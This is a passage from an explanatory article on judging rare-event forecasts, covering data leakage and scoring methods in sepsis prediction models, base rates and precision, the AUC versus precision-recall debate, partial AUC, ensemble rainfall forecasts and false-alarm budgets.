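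The AUC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 for scores before an order for fluids but only 0.53 for scores before an order for blood cultures, a test that doctors often order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Kamran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relied on the doctors' judgment. However, the median order for fluids came four minutes after the patient met the sepsis criteria, and fewer than a third of patients had such an order, so that cutoff removed few scores. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the blood-culture figure, 53%, as its headline result for early warnings. The lower AUC of 0.47 covers scores before any of the orders.

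Leakage is a risk for many other sepsis models. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies from intensive care. The machine-learning models often had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.99, but many relied on signs that appear close to the onset of sepsis or after it. Some studies gave too little detail about timing to show whether the model predicted sepsis or recognized it after it had begun.

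### Epic's reply and its second model

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organizations had used the same model with good results, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an alarm could speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspected sepsis. But the evidence for the lower death rate is weak. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trace the 44% to a study that compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alarm. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues point out that staff looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

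In 2021, Epic had also objected to an earlier Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, saying that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model first (Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A different threshold would have changed the number of false alarms, but not the AUC.

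In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The study compared the model's AUC before the onset of sepsis with its AUC before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

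| Health system | Before sepsis | Before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The new model outperformed the old one at all four and lost little when the researchers removed the later scores, so it appears to give some real warning before doctors act. But its results leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues set the threshold for a hit rate of 60%, which would drop to about 42% there if the excluded patients counted as misses.

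Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. For Sepsis-3, the most common research definition, the AUC didn't drop when they kept only scores from before an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or the antibiotics, which had already excluded most later scores. Removing scores from after an order for a lactate test is a better check, because that test doesn't set the onset date. This lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

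The high AUCs also depend on which patients are in the comparison. At Mass General Brigham, about two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

### Three ways to score the same model

Outside tests of Epic's first model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Hospitals and definitions of sepsis differ, but researchers also disagree about which of a patient's many scores to use. There are three common methods:

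- **Fixed time:** use one score per patient, from a set number of hours before sepsis began.
- **Highest score:** use one score per patient, the highest before sepsis began. This imitates an alarm that sounds the first time a patient crosses the threshold.
- **Continuous:** use every hourly score. A score counts as an event case if sepsis begins within the forecast horizon, such as the next six hours, and as a non-event case otherwise.

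*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applies all three to the same model and patients. Researchers in Germany trained a neural network on intensive-care records from a US hospital database, then ran it on 40,132 stays at the Charité hospital in Berlin, 10.3% of which involved sepsis.

Patients without sepsis have no onset time to count back from. One solution is to use their whole stay, up to seven days. Another is to match them with sepsis patients. The researchers paired each patient without sepsis with a random patient whose sepsis began within the length of the first patient's stay. If sepsis began 20 hours after admission, they ended the first patient's record at 20 hours too.

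| Method | AUC in Berlin, no matching | Effect of matching in Berlin | Effect of matching in US data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, six hours ahead | 0.61 | Little | −0.14 |
| Highest score of the stay | About 0.67 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| Continuous, six-hour horizon | 0.67 | Little | −0.06 |

The AUC for the same model on the same Berlin patients therefore ranges from 0.61 to about 0.75, depending on the method. Matching lowers the fixed-time result in the US data because, without it, the researchers compare patients about to develop sepsis with patients about to go home. The patients going home are usually well by then, so the model can easily tell the two groups apart.

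The method that gives the highest AUC varies between studies. The fixed-time AUC was the lowest in Berlin but by far the highest in a Danish study. In *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021) trained models on 19,976 hospital admissions. The best AUC was 0.91 when the models predicted sepsis from exactly 12 hours before it began, and 0.76 when they predicted every six hours whether it would begin in the next 12 hours. The fixed-time model had also wrongly learned that high blood oxygen is a sign of sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the way they selected the times introduced a bias.

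In the Berlin study, performance generally improved as sepsis came closer. On the US test patients, the continuous AUC rose from 0.84 with a six-hour horizon to 0.87 with a one-hour horizon. The fixed-time AUC was highest one hour ahead, at 0.92. The highest-score AUC reached 0.92 when limited to the last six hours, and hardly improved with shorter periods. With matching, the continuous AUC in Berlin was lower than the US figure by 0.11 at six hours and 0.08 at one hour.

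The researchers also tested horizons of up to 100 hours, when there should be little sign of sepsis. The AUC fell toward 0.5 in Berlin, as expected, but stayed well above that in the US data. The model may therefore have detected patients who were generally very ill, or practices at the hospital it was trained on, rather than approaching sepsis.

Even the continuous method mixes lead times. With a six-hour horizon, scores from one hour and six hours before sepsis both count as event cases, and the AUC doesn't show which of them the model got right.

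### Why longer stays have higher peaks

The highest-score method is flawed because longer stays tend to have higher peaks, even when the scores are random. If a model gives every patient a random number each hour, a patient who stays 100 hours gets 100 chances at a high number, while one who stays ten hours gets only ten.

In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the rest. Suppose a model gave two patients with these median stays a random score every hour. Each of the 354 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the patient with sepsis would have the higher peak 268 times out of 354, giving the model an AUC of 0.76.

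The advantage reverses if only the scores before sepsis count. The median patient with sepsis met the criteria five hours after admission. The other patients never met them, so their scores presumably ran until discharge. The random model would then have an AUC of 5 ÷ 91, or 0.05.

Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so a longer stay adds far fewer independent chances, and the effect is much smaller but in the same direction. It probably makes the Michigan AUC of 0.87 too high and the 0.62 too low, so part of the drop between them may be unrelated to lead time. The same bias could help explain how the AUC before treatment fell below 0.5. It matters less for the comparison with the simple model, which had the same patients and cutoffs.

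### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second model on 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits. The model ran silently, so its alarms couldn't influence the doctors. The researchers scored it in two ways, both with an alarm threshold of 25.

| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one case | A whole visit | One hour of a visit |
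| Score used | Highest in the 8 hours before sepsis, or in the whole visit if there was none | Highest in the past 2 hours |
| Event | Sepsis during the visit | Sepsis in the next 8 hours |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Precision | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alarms per correct alarm | 6 | 24 |

The two precision figures differ partly because one counts patients and the other counts predictions. If a patient has an alarm every hour for a day and then develops sepsis, scoring by patient gives one correct alarm. Scoring by prediction gives about eight correct alarms and sixteen false ones, because the earlier alarms came more than eight hours before the sepsis. A nurse who has to respond to each alarm needs the precision by prediction, while a manager deciding which patients to put on a watch list can use the precision by patient.

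The 2021 Michigan study found a similar gap for Epic's first model. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff responding only to each patient's first alarm would have to examine 15 patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded to every alarm and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have to examine 109.

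The AUC by patient is harder to defend. Tuttle and colleagues point out that it takes the patients with sepsis from one period and the others from another, and that nobody can choose the eight hours before sepsis without knowing when it will begin. The results leave out any false alarms the patients with sepsis had earlier. The patients without sepsis had short visits (median 4.7 hours), so they had few chances to set off a false alarm. At Michigan, long stays gave the patients without sepsis extra chances, so the direction of the bias depends on the hospital.

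The second model's 0.62 isn't definitive either. Dutta and colleagues also scored it by prediction with an eight-hour horizon and got 0.84. Their hospitals had trained the model on their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. The calculations also differed, because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission and so compared only patients who had been in the hospital equally long. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, so a model can do well in a pooled comparison partly by giving new arrivals higher scores.

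A longer horizon can raise precision while the AUC falls, as it did at Emory in Wong and colleagues' study:

| Horizon | AUC by prediction | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.86 | 4% |
| 12 hours | 0.84 | 5% |
| Rest of the stay | 0.76 | 14% |

The alarms are the same in each row. More of them count as correct with a longer horizon because sepsis has more time to develop, so comparing precision across horizons is a poor way to judge which forecast is better.

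**Silencing repeated alarms.** Hospitals often silence an alarm for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced each patient's alarms for eight hours after an alarm, the AUC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think false alarms early in a visit triggered the silencing, which then blocked alarms that would have come just before sepsis.

In Berlin, with the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, patients without sepsis had 0.55 alarms an hour and patients with it had 0.74. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours reduced these rates to 0.14 and 0.18. Staff would be interrupted far less often, but alarms would still be nearly as common in patients without sepsis as in patients with it.

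### A procedure for comparing lead times

These studies suggest a way to find out how much accuracy a hospital gives up for earlier warnings.

1. Choose the lead times in advance, such as 2, 6 and 12 hours, according to what staff could do with them. Test each on the same patients. This excludes anyone who developed sepsis too soon after arrival for the longest lead time, so report how many there were. In the Boston study, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission, and no hospital alarm could have given those patients 12 hours' notice.

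2. End each patient's record at the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, and count the lead time back from there. Use only information that had reached the record by the time of each score. Some orders are routine, so repeat the test with different orders as the sign of suspicion, as Kamran and colleagues did.

3. Match the observation times. Give each patient without sepsis an artificial onset, copied from a sepsis patient who had been in the hospital equally long, and take their score the same number of hours before it.

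4. Draw a separate ROC curve for each lead time, using one score per patient.

5. Choose a false-alarm rate that the hospital can accept and read the hit rate from each curve at that rate. The threshold will usually differ between lead times.

The German researchers would object to the third step if the aim were to predict how a model will perform on a ward. They prefer the continuous method without matching because staff monitor every patient until discharge, including those who are nearly well, so it makes sense to count alarms over whole stays before switching a system on. But comparing lead times requires patients with and without sepsis who are similar in everything except the coming illness, and matching removes one large difference between them.

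An invented example shows what a separate curve for each lead time adds. Scores for patients who develop sepsis and for those who don't are bell-shaped with equal spread, and the separation between the two groups, d′, shrinks as the lead time grows.

| Lead time | d′ | AUC | Hit rate at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.5 | 0.86 | 59% |
| 6 hours | 1.0 | 0.76 | 39% |
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% |

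Suppose a researcher pools the three equal-sized sets of sepsis scores and compares them with the same scores from patients without sepsis. The pooled AUC is the average of the three, 0.75. A hospital that needs 12 hours' notice might buy the system because of that figure, then find that it misses almost four cases in five. The researcher could also raise the pooled AUC to 0.80 by including three times as many two-hour scores, without improving the forecast at any lead time.

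## Allowing for rarity: base rates, precision and the dispute over AUC

Most of the sepsis alarms in these hospitals were false, even when the model had a high AUC, mainly because few patients developed sepsis. Finley's tornado forecasts also produced more false alarms than hits because tornadoes were so rare.

### Calculating precision from the base rate

Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts of an event with a base rate of 1%. The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. There are 100 events, so the forecaster gets 80 hits. There are also 9,900 non-events, and 5% of them bring a false alarm, which makes 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms are correct, a precision of 14%. As a formula:

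precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The next table keeps the same hit rate and false-alarm rate and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Hits per 10,000 forecasts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

All three rows correspond to the same point on a ROC plot. For half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%, the forecaster would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08% without losing any hits.

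*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015; "C-statistic" is another name for AUC) describes a real case from the 1990s. An 18-year-old student who had given blood learned by letter that her HIV test was positive and that a second type of test was inconclusive. The first test detected almost every infection and had a false-alarm rate of only 0.5%. But only about one in 5,000 female students her age had HIV at the time, so even after the positive result, her chance of having it was around 4%.

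Precision is even harder to infer from an AUC than from an operating point. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives rough figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. Its precision is about 70% if half the people go on to commit violence, 25% if a tenth do and 10% if 3% do. These figures also depend on the threshold. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of violence by 2.3 in the first case and 3.6 in the last, so the figures can't come from the same operating point. At the operating point used in the first case, precision at the 3% base rate would be about 7%.

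### Why a longer horizon raises precision

The base rate depends on the forecast horizon as well as on how often the event occurs. If events occur at random, once per 1,000 hours on average, 0.6% of six-hour periods and 4.7% of 48-hour periods contain at least one event.

A forecast with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% at both horizons has a precision of 9% at six hours and 44% at 48 hours, although it separates events from non-events no better at the longer horizon. Even the precision of alarms given at random would rise from 0.6% to 4.7%. Forecasts often separate events from non-events less well at longer horizons, but their precision can still rise, as it did for the sepsis alarms at Emory.

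One remedy is to divide precision by the base rate. Random forecasts then score 1 at every horizon. But the forecast in the example scores 14.7 at six hours and 9.4 at 48 hours, so it now appears to get worse, even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate haven't changed. This is because precision can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ base rate, which is 167 at six hours and 21 at 48 hours. If the base rate were 50%, even a perfect forecast would score only 2.

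Using odds instead of probabilities avoids this. Dividing the odds that an alarm is correct by the overall odds of an event gives 16 at both horizons. But this ratio is also the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, so removing the base rate completely from precision leads back to the two numbers on the ROC plot.

### The case against AUC for rare events

Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that hospitals shouldn't use AUC to choose an early-warning score, which alerts staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is deteriorating. This happens about 0.02 times per patient per day, or twice a day among 100 patients. They illustrate the problem with two sample scores, each at one threshold:

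| | Red score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Hit rate | 85% | 70% |
| Precision | 11% | 30% |
| Alerts per day for 100 patients | 16 | 6 |

The red score has the higher AUC, but no threshold gives it a precision above about 11%. Each week, it would catch about two more deteriorating patients than the blue score, but staff would have to answer 70 more alerts. Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the blue score because they expect so many alerts to disrupt the ward and make staff less responsive. On a ROC plot, the false-alarm rates of the red and blue scores would be roughly 14% and 4%, only a tenth of the plot's width apart.

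Most of the area under a ROC curve lies at false-alarm rates that no hospital would accept. With a base rate of 2%, even a score that caught every deterioration would have a precision below 10% at any false-alarm rate above 20%, which covers four fifths of the plot. With a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be below 10% at any false-alarm rate above 1%, which covers almost the whole plot.

Several researchers therefore recommend the precision-recall curve, which shows precision and hit rate ("recall") at every threshold. These are the same two measures used in the performance diagram. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) accepts ROC curves for outcomes such as voter turnout, where events and non-events are both common, but recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for predicting wars. Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) simulated medical tests and found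 that when 1% of people had the disease, a test could have an AUC above 0.9 but a precision below 0.2. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) reached a similar conclusion from simulated scores.

AUC, like the ROC curve, also ignores whether the forecast probabilities are right. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four sets of solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts were the worst at ranking the days, but they had a better Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) than Trinity College Dublin's, at 0.184 compared with 0.193. The Dublin probabilities were generally too high. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing a ROC curve beside a reliability diagram, which plots how often the event followed each forecast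 probability, and a Murphy diagram, which plots the average loss for users who weigh misses and false alarms differently.

### The case for AUC

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which is useful for some purposes. Someone comparing flood forecasts in a wet region and a dry one may want to know whether the forecasters separate floods from non-floods equally well. Precision would probably be higher in the wet region just because floods are more common there.

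Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested how the base rate affects AUC using three simulated forecasts, with separations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They set the base rate at 50%, 10% and 1% and ran each combination 1,000 times. The typical AUC of each forecast stayed the same at all three base rates, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In another simulation, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 at a base rate of 10% and 0.39 at 1%.

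Critics say the ROC curve hides poor precision. Richardson and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from the curve, so no information is missing. They trace the criticism to a 2006 paper by Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich, which said that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" when non-events far outnumber events, but didn't test the claim.

Richardson and colleagues also tried to correct the precision-recall area for the base rate by subtracting the base rate, dividing by it and rescaling the result. None of these corrections worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each forecast's curve.

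Their defense of AUC holds only if the additional non-events are as hard to recognize as the original ones. They showed this with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to its target. Adding non-events at random left the AUC unchanged. When they added only copies of the lowest-scoring non-event, the AUC rose toward 1, while the area under the precision-recall curve stayed the same.

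This condition often fails in forecasting. A tornado forecaster could raise the AUC by including thousands of clear winter nights, just as counting every quiet minute would inflate the d′ of tornado warnings. Ecologists predicting where a species lives have the same problem when their map extends far beyond its range. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, recommend the precision-recall area partly because these easy cases affect it less. But they warn that no measure gives an absolute score that researchers can compare across datasets.

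AUC also depends on how much the true risks vary. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023) cites a calculation for patients whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A model that gave every patient exactly the right probability would have an AUC of only 0.83. An equally good model would get a lower AUC at a hospital whose patients all have similar risks.

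A difference in AUC between two settings is only a starting point. Muralitharan, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, reviewed 24 studies with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.97. In one, 0.3% of emergency visits involved a cardiac arrest within 24 hours. In another, over half the patients had unstable breathing or circulation. Comparing precision between these two studies would be pointless because precision depends on the base rate. Comparing AUCs avoids that problem, but the models still predicted different events in different patients.

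### What the precision-recall area rewards

When two forecasts cover the same cases, they share a base rate, so at any given hit rate the one with fewer false alarms has the higher precision. If one forecast's ROC curve is higher everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too. The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can therefore rank the two forecasts differently only if the forecasts' curves cross.

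*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains what causes such disagreements. Both areas can be calculated from the false-alarm rates found by setting the threshold at each event's score in turn. AUC is one minus the average of these rates. For the precision-recall area, each rate is first divided by the share of all cases that have an alarm at that threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of non-events before being subtracted from one. Few cases have an alarm at a high threshold, so this division gives more weight to false alarms with high scores.

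The ten river days from the first section show the effect. The four floods scored 92, 81, 66 and 37. The forecaster ranked the flood that scored 66 just below a dry day that scored 74, and the flood that scored 37 just below a dry day that scored 45. Suppose a better forecaster corrected one of these mistakes by swapping the scores of that pair.

| | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.83 | 0.83 |
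| Swap 74 and 66 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Swap 45 and 37 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Both corrections raise the AUC by the same amount, but the precision-recall area rises more when the forecaster corrects the mistake near the top of the ranking. That correction is more useful to someone who acts only on the highest scores, because they can then catch three floods with no false alarms. The other correction is more useful to someone who has to catch all four floods, because it reduces their false alarms from three to two.

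McDermott and colleagues therefore reject the common advice to use the precision-recall area whenever events are rare. They found the advice in 424 papers, of which 167 gave no source and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. They recommend AUC when nobody knows how the forecasts will be used, or when misses are especially harmful, as in cancer screening. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top-ranked cases matter, as in choosing molecules for costly drug tests.

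They also warn against using precision-recall area to choose a model for groups with different base rates. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly picked the version of a model with the largest precision-recall area. This mainly improved rankings in the 5% group, and in one experiment it worsened them in the 1% group. Picking by AUC improved both groups about equally. On four real datasets, the effect was mild and inconsistent when the groups' base rates were similar, but it grew as the difference in base rates increased. Someone choosing a single flood model for both a wet region and a dry region could have the same problem.

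### Partial AUC

Users who can accept only a few false alarms can also keep the ROC curve but measure only the part they would use. The partial AUC is the area under the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate, often 10%. Analysts usually rescale it so that a random forecast still gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Richardson and colleagues simulated two forecasts to show why this matters. Both have the same AUC, but forecast A is better at picking out events near the top of the ranking. The figures below follow from the score distributions the researchers chose.

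| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Partial AUC, up to a 10% false-alarm rate | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | 32% | 4% |
| Hit rate at a 10% false-alarm rate | 56% | 34% |
| Hit rate at a 50% false-alarm rate | 84% | 94% |

With a base rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, forecast A would have a precision of 24% and forecast B 4%. The partial AUC shows this difference and, like the full AUC, doesn't change with the base rate.

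The limit has to suit the task, though. Richardson and colleagues describe a laboratory that can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest a partial AUC with the 10% limit. But 100 antibodies are only 0.1% of the total, while a 10% false-alarm rate would allow nearly 10,000 wrong choices. A limit of 0.1% would fit better. Researchers should set the limit before they see the results, because when two curves cross, the limit can determine which forecast scores higher.

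| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How well do the scores rank events above non-events overall? | AUC |
| How well do they do so at false-alarm rates that users would accept? | Partial AUC |
| At this base rate, how does precision change as the threshold falls? | Precision-recall curve |
| What share of alarms will be correct at this threshold and base rate? | Precision |
| Does the event happen as often as the probabilities say? | Reliability diagram |

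### Choosing a threshold when events become rarer

None of these measures determines where to put the threshold. Some analysts choose the threshold that maximizes accuracy, which works badly for rare events for the same reason that accuracy was a poor measure of Finley's forecasts. According to Minus, one group of researchers advised against AUC after finding that models with a high AUC could have a very low hit rate at the threshold that maximized accuracy. That result reflects the choice of threshold more than a flaw in AUC.

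Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, argues that other common measures share this fault. One is the F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate. As events become rarer, the threshold that maximizes such a measure moves toward an extreme, where there are alarms all the time or none at all. He proposes maximizing a different measure:

hit rate ÷ (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

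The user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value penalizes false alarms more heavily. The formula doesn't include the base rate, so the best threshold stays the same however rare the event is.

The table compares this rule with accuracy for a forecast with bell-shaped scores and a d′ of 2, with α set at 0.9.

| Base rate | Most accurate threshold: hit rate | Precision | Nikolopoulos's threshold: hit rate | Precision |
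|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 67% | 62% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 63% | 62% | 1.3% |

At the lower base rate, a forecaster who maximizes accuracy catches almost nothing. Nikolopoulos's rule keeps the hit rate at 62%, but nearly 99% of its alarms are false. The rule makes sense only if a miss becomes about ten times as harmful when the event becomes ten times as rare. Nikolopoulos states this assumption and says it suits areas such as bank supervision, where one missed crisis can be disastrous. It wouldn't suit a farmer, who loses the same crop to frost whether frost comes every year or every ten years. The measure is therefore useful to someone whose tolerance for false alarms doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

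Nikolopoulos also says that AUC approaches 1 as events become rarer. That conflicts with Richardson and colleagues' simulations. It also conflicts with his own assumption that the scores of events and non-events keep the same distributions, which would keep the AUC constant.

### ROC curves from a limited number of weather simulations

In practice, however, AUC can depend on the base rate if a forecast has too few distinct scores. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an ensemble of 50 simulations, and a simple way to get a probability of heavy rain is to count how many predict it. *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events* (Ben Bouallègue and Richardson, 2021) uses a year of these forecasts to study daily rainfall above 50 millimeters, which has a base rate of about 1% across the world's weather stations.

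With 50 simulations, the lowest probability above zero is 2%. In many cases no simulation predicts such heavy rain, so they all score zero, even though some are riskier than others. The points on the ROC plot cluster near the bottom left corner, and a long straight line joins the last of them to the top right corner. As a rule of thumb, half the curve is missing when the base rate is one divided by the number of simulations, or 2% for an ensemble of 50.

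Ben Bouallègue and Richardson calculated the AUC in two ways. The usual method includes the long straight line. The other fits two bell-shaped distributions to the points and uses them to fill in the missing part of the curve. The table shows how much the AUC rose after various changes to the forecasts.

| Change | Straight-line AUC | Fitted AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting one day ahead instead of five | +4.8% | +4.2% |
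| Adding random variation to each simulation's rainfall | +4.5% | No change |
| Doing the same with two random versions of each simulation | +7.9% | No change |

Rain at a single station varies more than the average over a large area, and the random variation represents this difference. It also separates some of the tied forecasts. It may push a simulation that predicts 45 millimeters above 50, while one that predicts a dry day will stay well below. The variation contains no new information about any particular day, yet it raised the straight-line AUC almost as much as shortening the lead time by four days. Comparing lead times can therefore mislead if the forecasts use different numbers of simulations or different processing.

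The higher straight-line AUC reflects a benefit to people who would act on a chance of less than 2%, because they can now tell some of the low-risk days apart. Other users gain little. Ben Bouallègue and Richardson got a similar benefit without random numbers by ranking the zero-probability cases by average rainfall across the 50 simulations, which brought the straight-line AUC close to the fitted AUC.

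They also compared regions, seasons and rainfall levels with different base rates. The straight-line AUC dropped when the base rate was below 3%, although the fitted AUC rose slightly as events became rarer. They recommend calculating both. If the straight-line AUC is much lower than the fitted one, the forecaster could probably make better forecasts from the same simulations.

### How many events a test needs

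Rarity also makes estimates less certain, because a test of reasonable size contains few events. If the true hit rate is 80%, a test with 10 independent events will usually give a result within about 25 percentage points of it. With 100 events the margin is about 8 points, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5. Adding non-events doesn't narrow the margin, because the hit rate is calculated only from events.

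*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) tests whether a low base rate or a small number of events makes AUC unreliable. The researchers used health records in which 0.92% of patients attempted suicide, and drew many samples of different sizes and base rates. A sample of 50,000 patients with a base rate of 0.92% and one of 100,000 with a base rate of 0.46% each include about 460 events. Minus, whose thesis describes an earlier version of the study, found no consistent difference in reliability between such pairs, so the number of events mattered rather than the base rate.

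In samples of 100,000, the 95% confidence interval for AUC was about 0.04 wide with 460 events and 0.02 wide with 1,837. With fewer than 200 events, many estimates were wrong by more than 0.1, which is larger than most of the differences between lead times in the sepsis studies. With 1,000 events, the average error was close to zero. The researchers trained a new model on each sample, so some of the error came from unstable models. A test of a finished forecast may therefore need fewer events.

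A thousand events can still take a long time to collect. If an event happens once per 1,000 hours at a weather station, recording 1,000 of them there will take 114 years. Fifty stations could record that many in a little over two years, but a storm that hits ten stations at once provides less evidence than ten separate storms.

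## Reporting hits, lead time and false alarms together

A forecast can have a high hit rate and high precision even if every alarm comes only a minute before the event. Also reporting the average lead time doesn't solve this, because the average excludes false alarms and usually excludes misses. Researchers in several fields have found ways to report hits, lead time and false alarms together, but with each method a forecaster can make the results look better without improving the forecast.

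### Hit rate at a fixed false-alarm budget

One method starts with a false-alarm budget, the number of false alarms per hour, day or year that users will accept. The analyst sets the alarm threshold so that the forecast produces that many false alarms, then calculates the share of events for which users would have been warned at least a certain time ahead.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, used this method for predictions about drivers. The cars in their study can steer and control their speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and can switch the assistance on or off. Some models predicted whether the driver would switch it on within the next three seconds, and others whether the driver would take back control. The table gives the best model's hit rate for each task at one false alarm per hour of driving.

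| Event to predict | Any lead | At least 1 second | At least 2 seconds | At least 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches assistance on | 7.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Driver takes over | 28.1% | 27.7% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| Driver takes over, with pedal and steering signals withheld | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

The percentages in the first row fit a test set of about 218 events. The model caught 16 of them, nine with at least two seconds' notice and only one with at least three. It also gave about 17 false alarms in 17.4 hours of test driving. Its precision was therefore nearly 50%, even though it missed 93% of the events.

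In the last column, an alarm counts only if it comes three seconds early. These models predict only three seconds ahead, so the alarm has to come at the very start of that period. Part of the drop from 4.1% to 0.5% therefore comes from the short horizon, and a fair test of three seconds' notice would need a longer one.

The second and third rows show how much the results depend on when the event is taken to start. A driver takes over by braking, accelerating or steering, and the movement can begin before the assistance switches off. A model with access to the brake pedal signal may therefore "predict" a takeover that the driver has already begun, just as a sepsis model can detect a doctor's order for antibiotics. When Wang and colleagues withheld such signals and ended the data at least a second before the driver's first movement, the best model predicted two of 92 takeovers.

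They also chose each threshold after seeing the test scores, so the number of false alarms matched the budget exactly. A car maker would have to choose the threshold in advance, and might get many more or fewer false alarms on the road.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (Singh, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. The study's events come from a statistical test that flags a stock when its price accelerates too fast for ordinary random movement. Every trading day, a model ranked 350 US stocks by the chance that the test would start flagging them within the next ten trading days. Singh set alert thresholds on earlier data to allow 0.5, 1 or 2 false alerts per stock per year, then applied them unchanged to later data. Alerts for the same stock within five days counted as one.

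| Budget | Actual false alerts per stock per year | Episodes caught | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 trading days |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 trading days |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 trading days |

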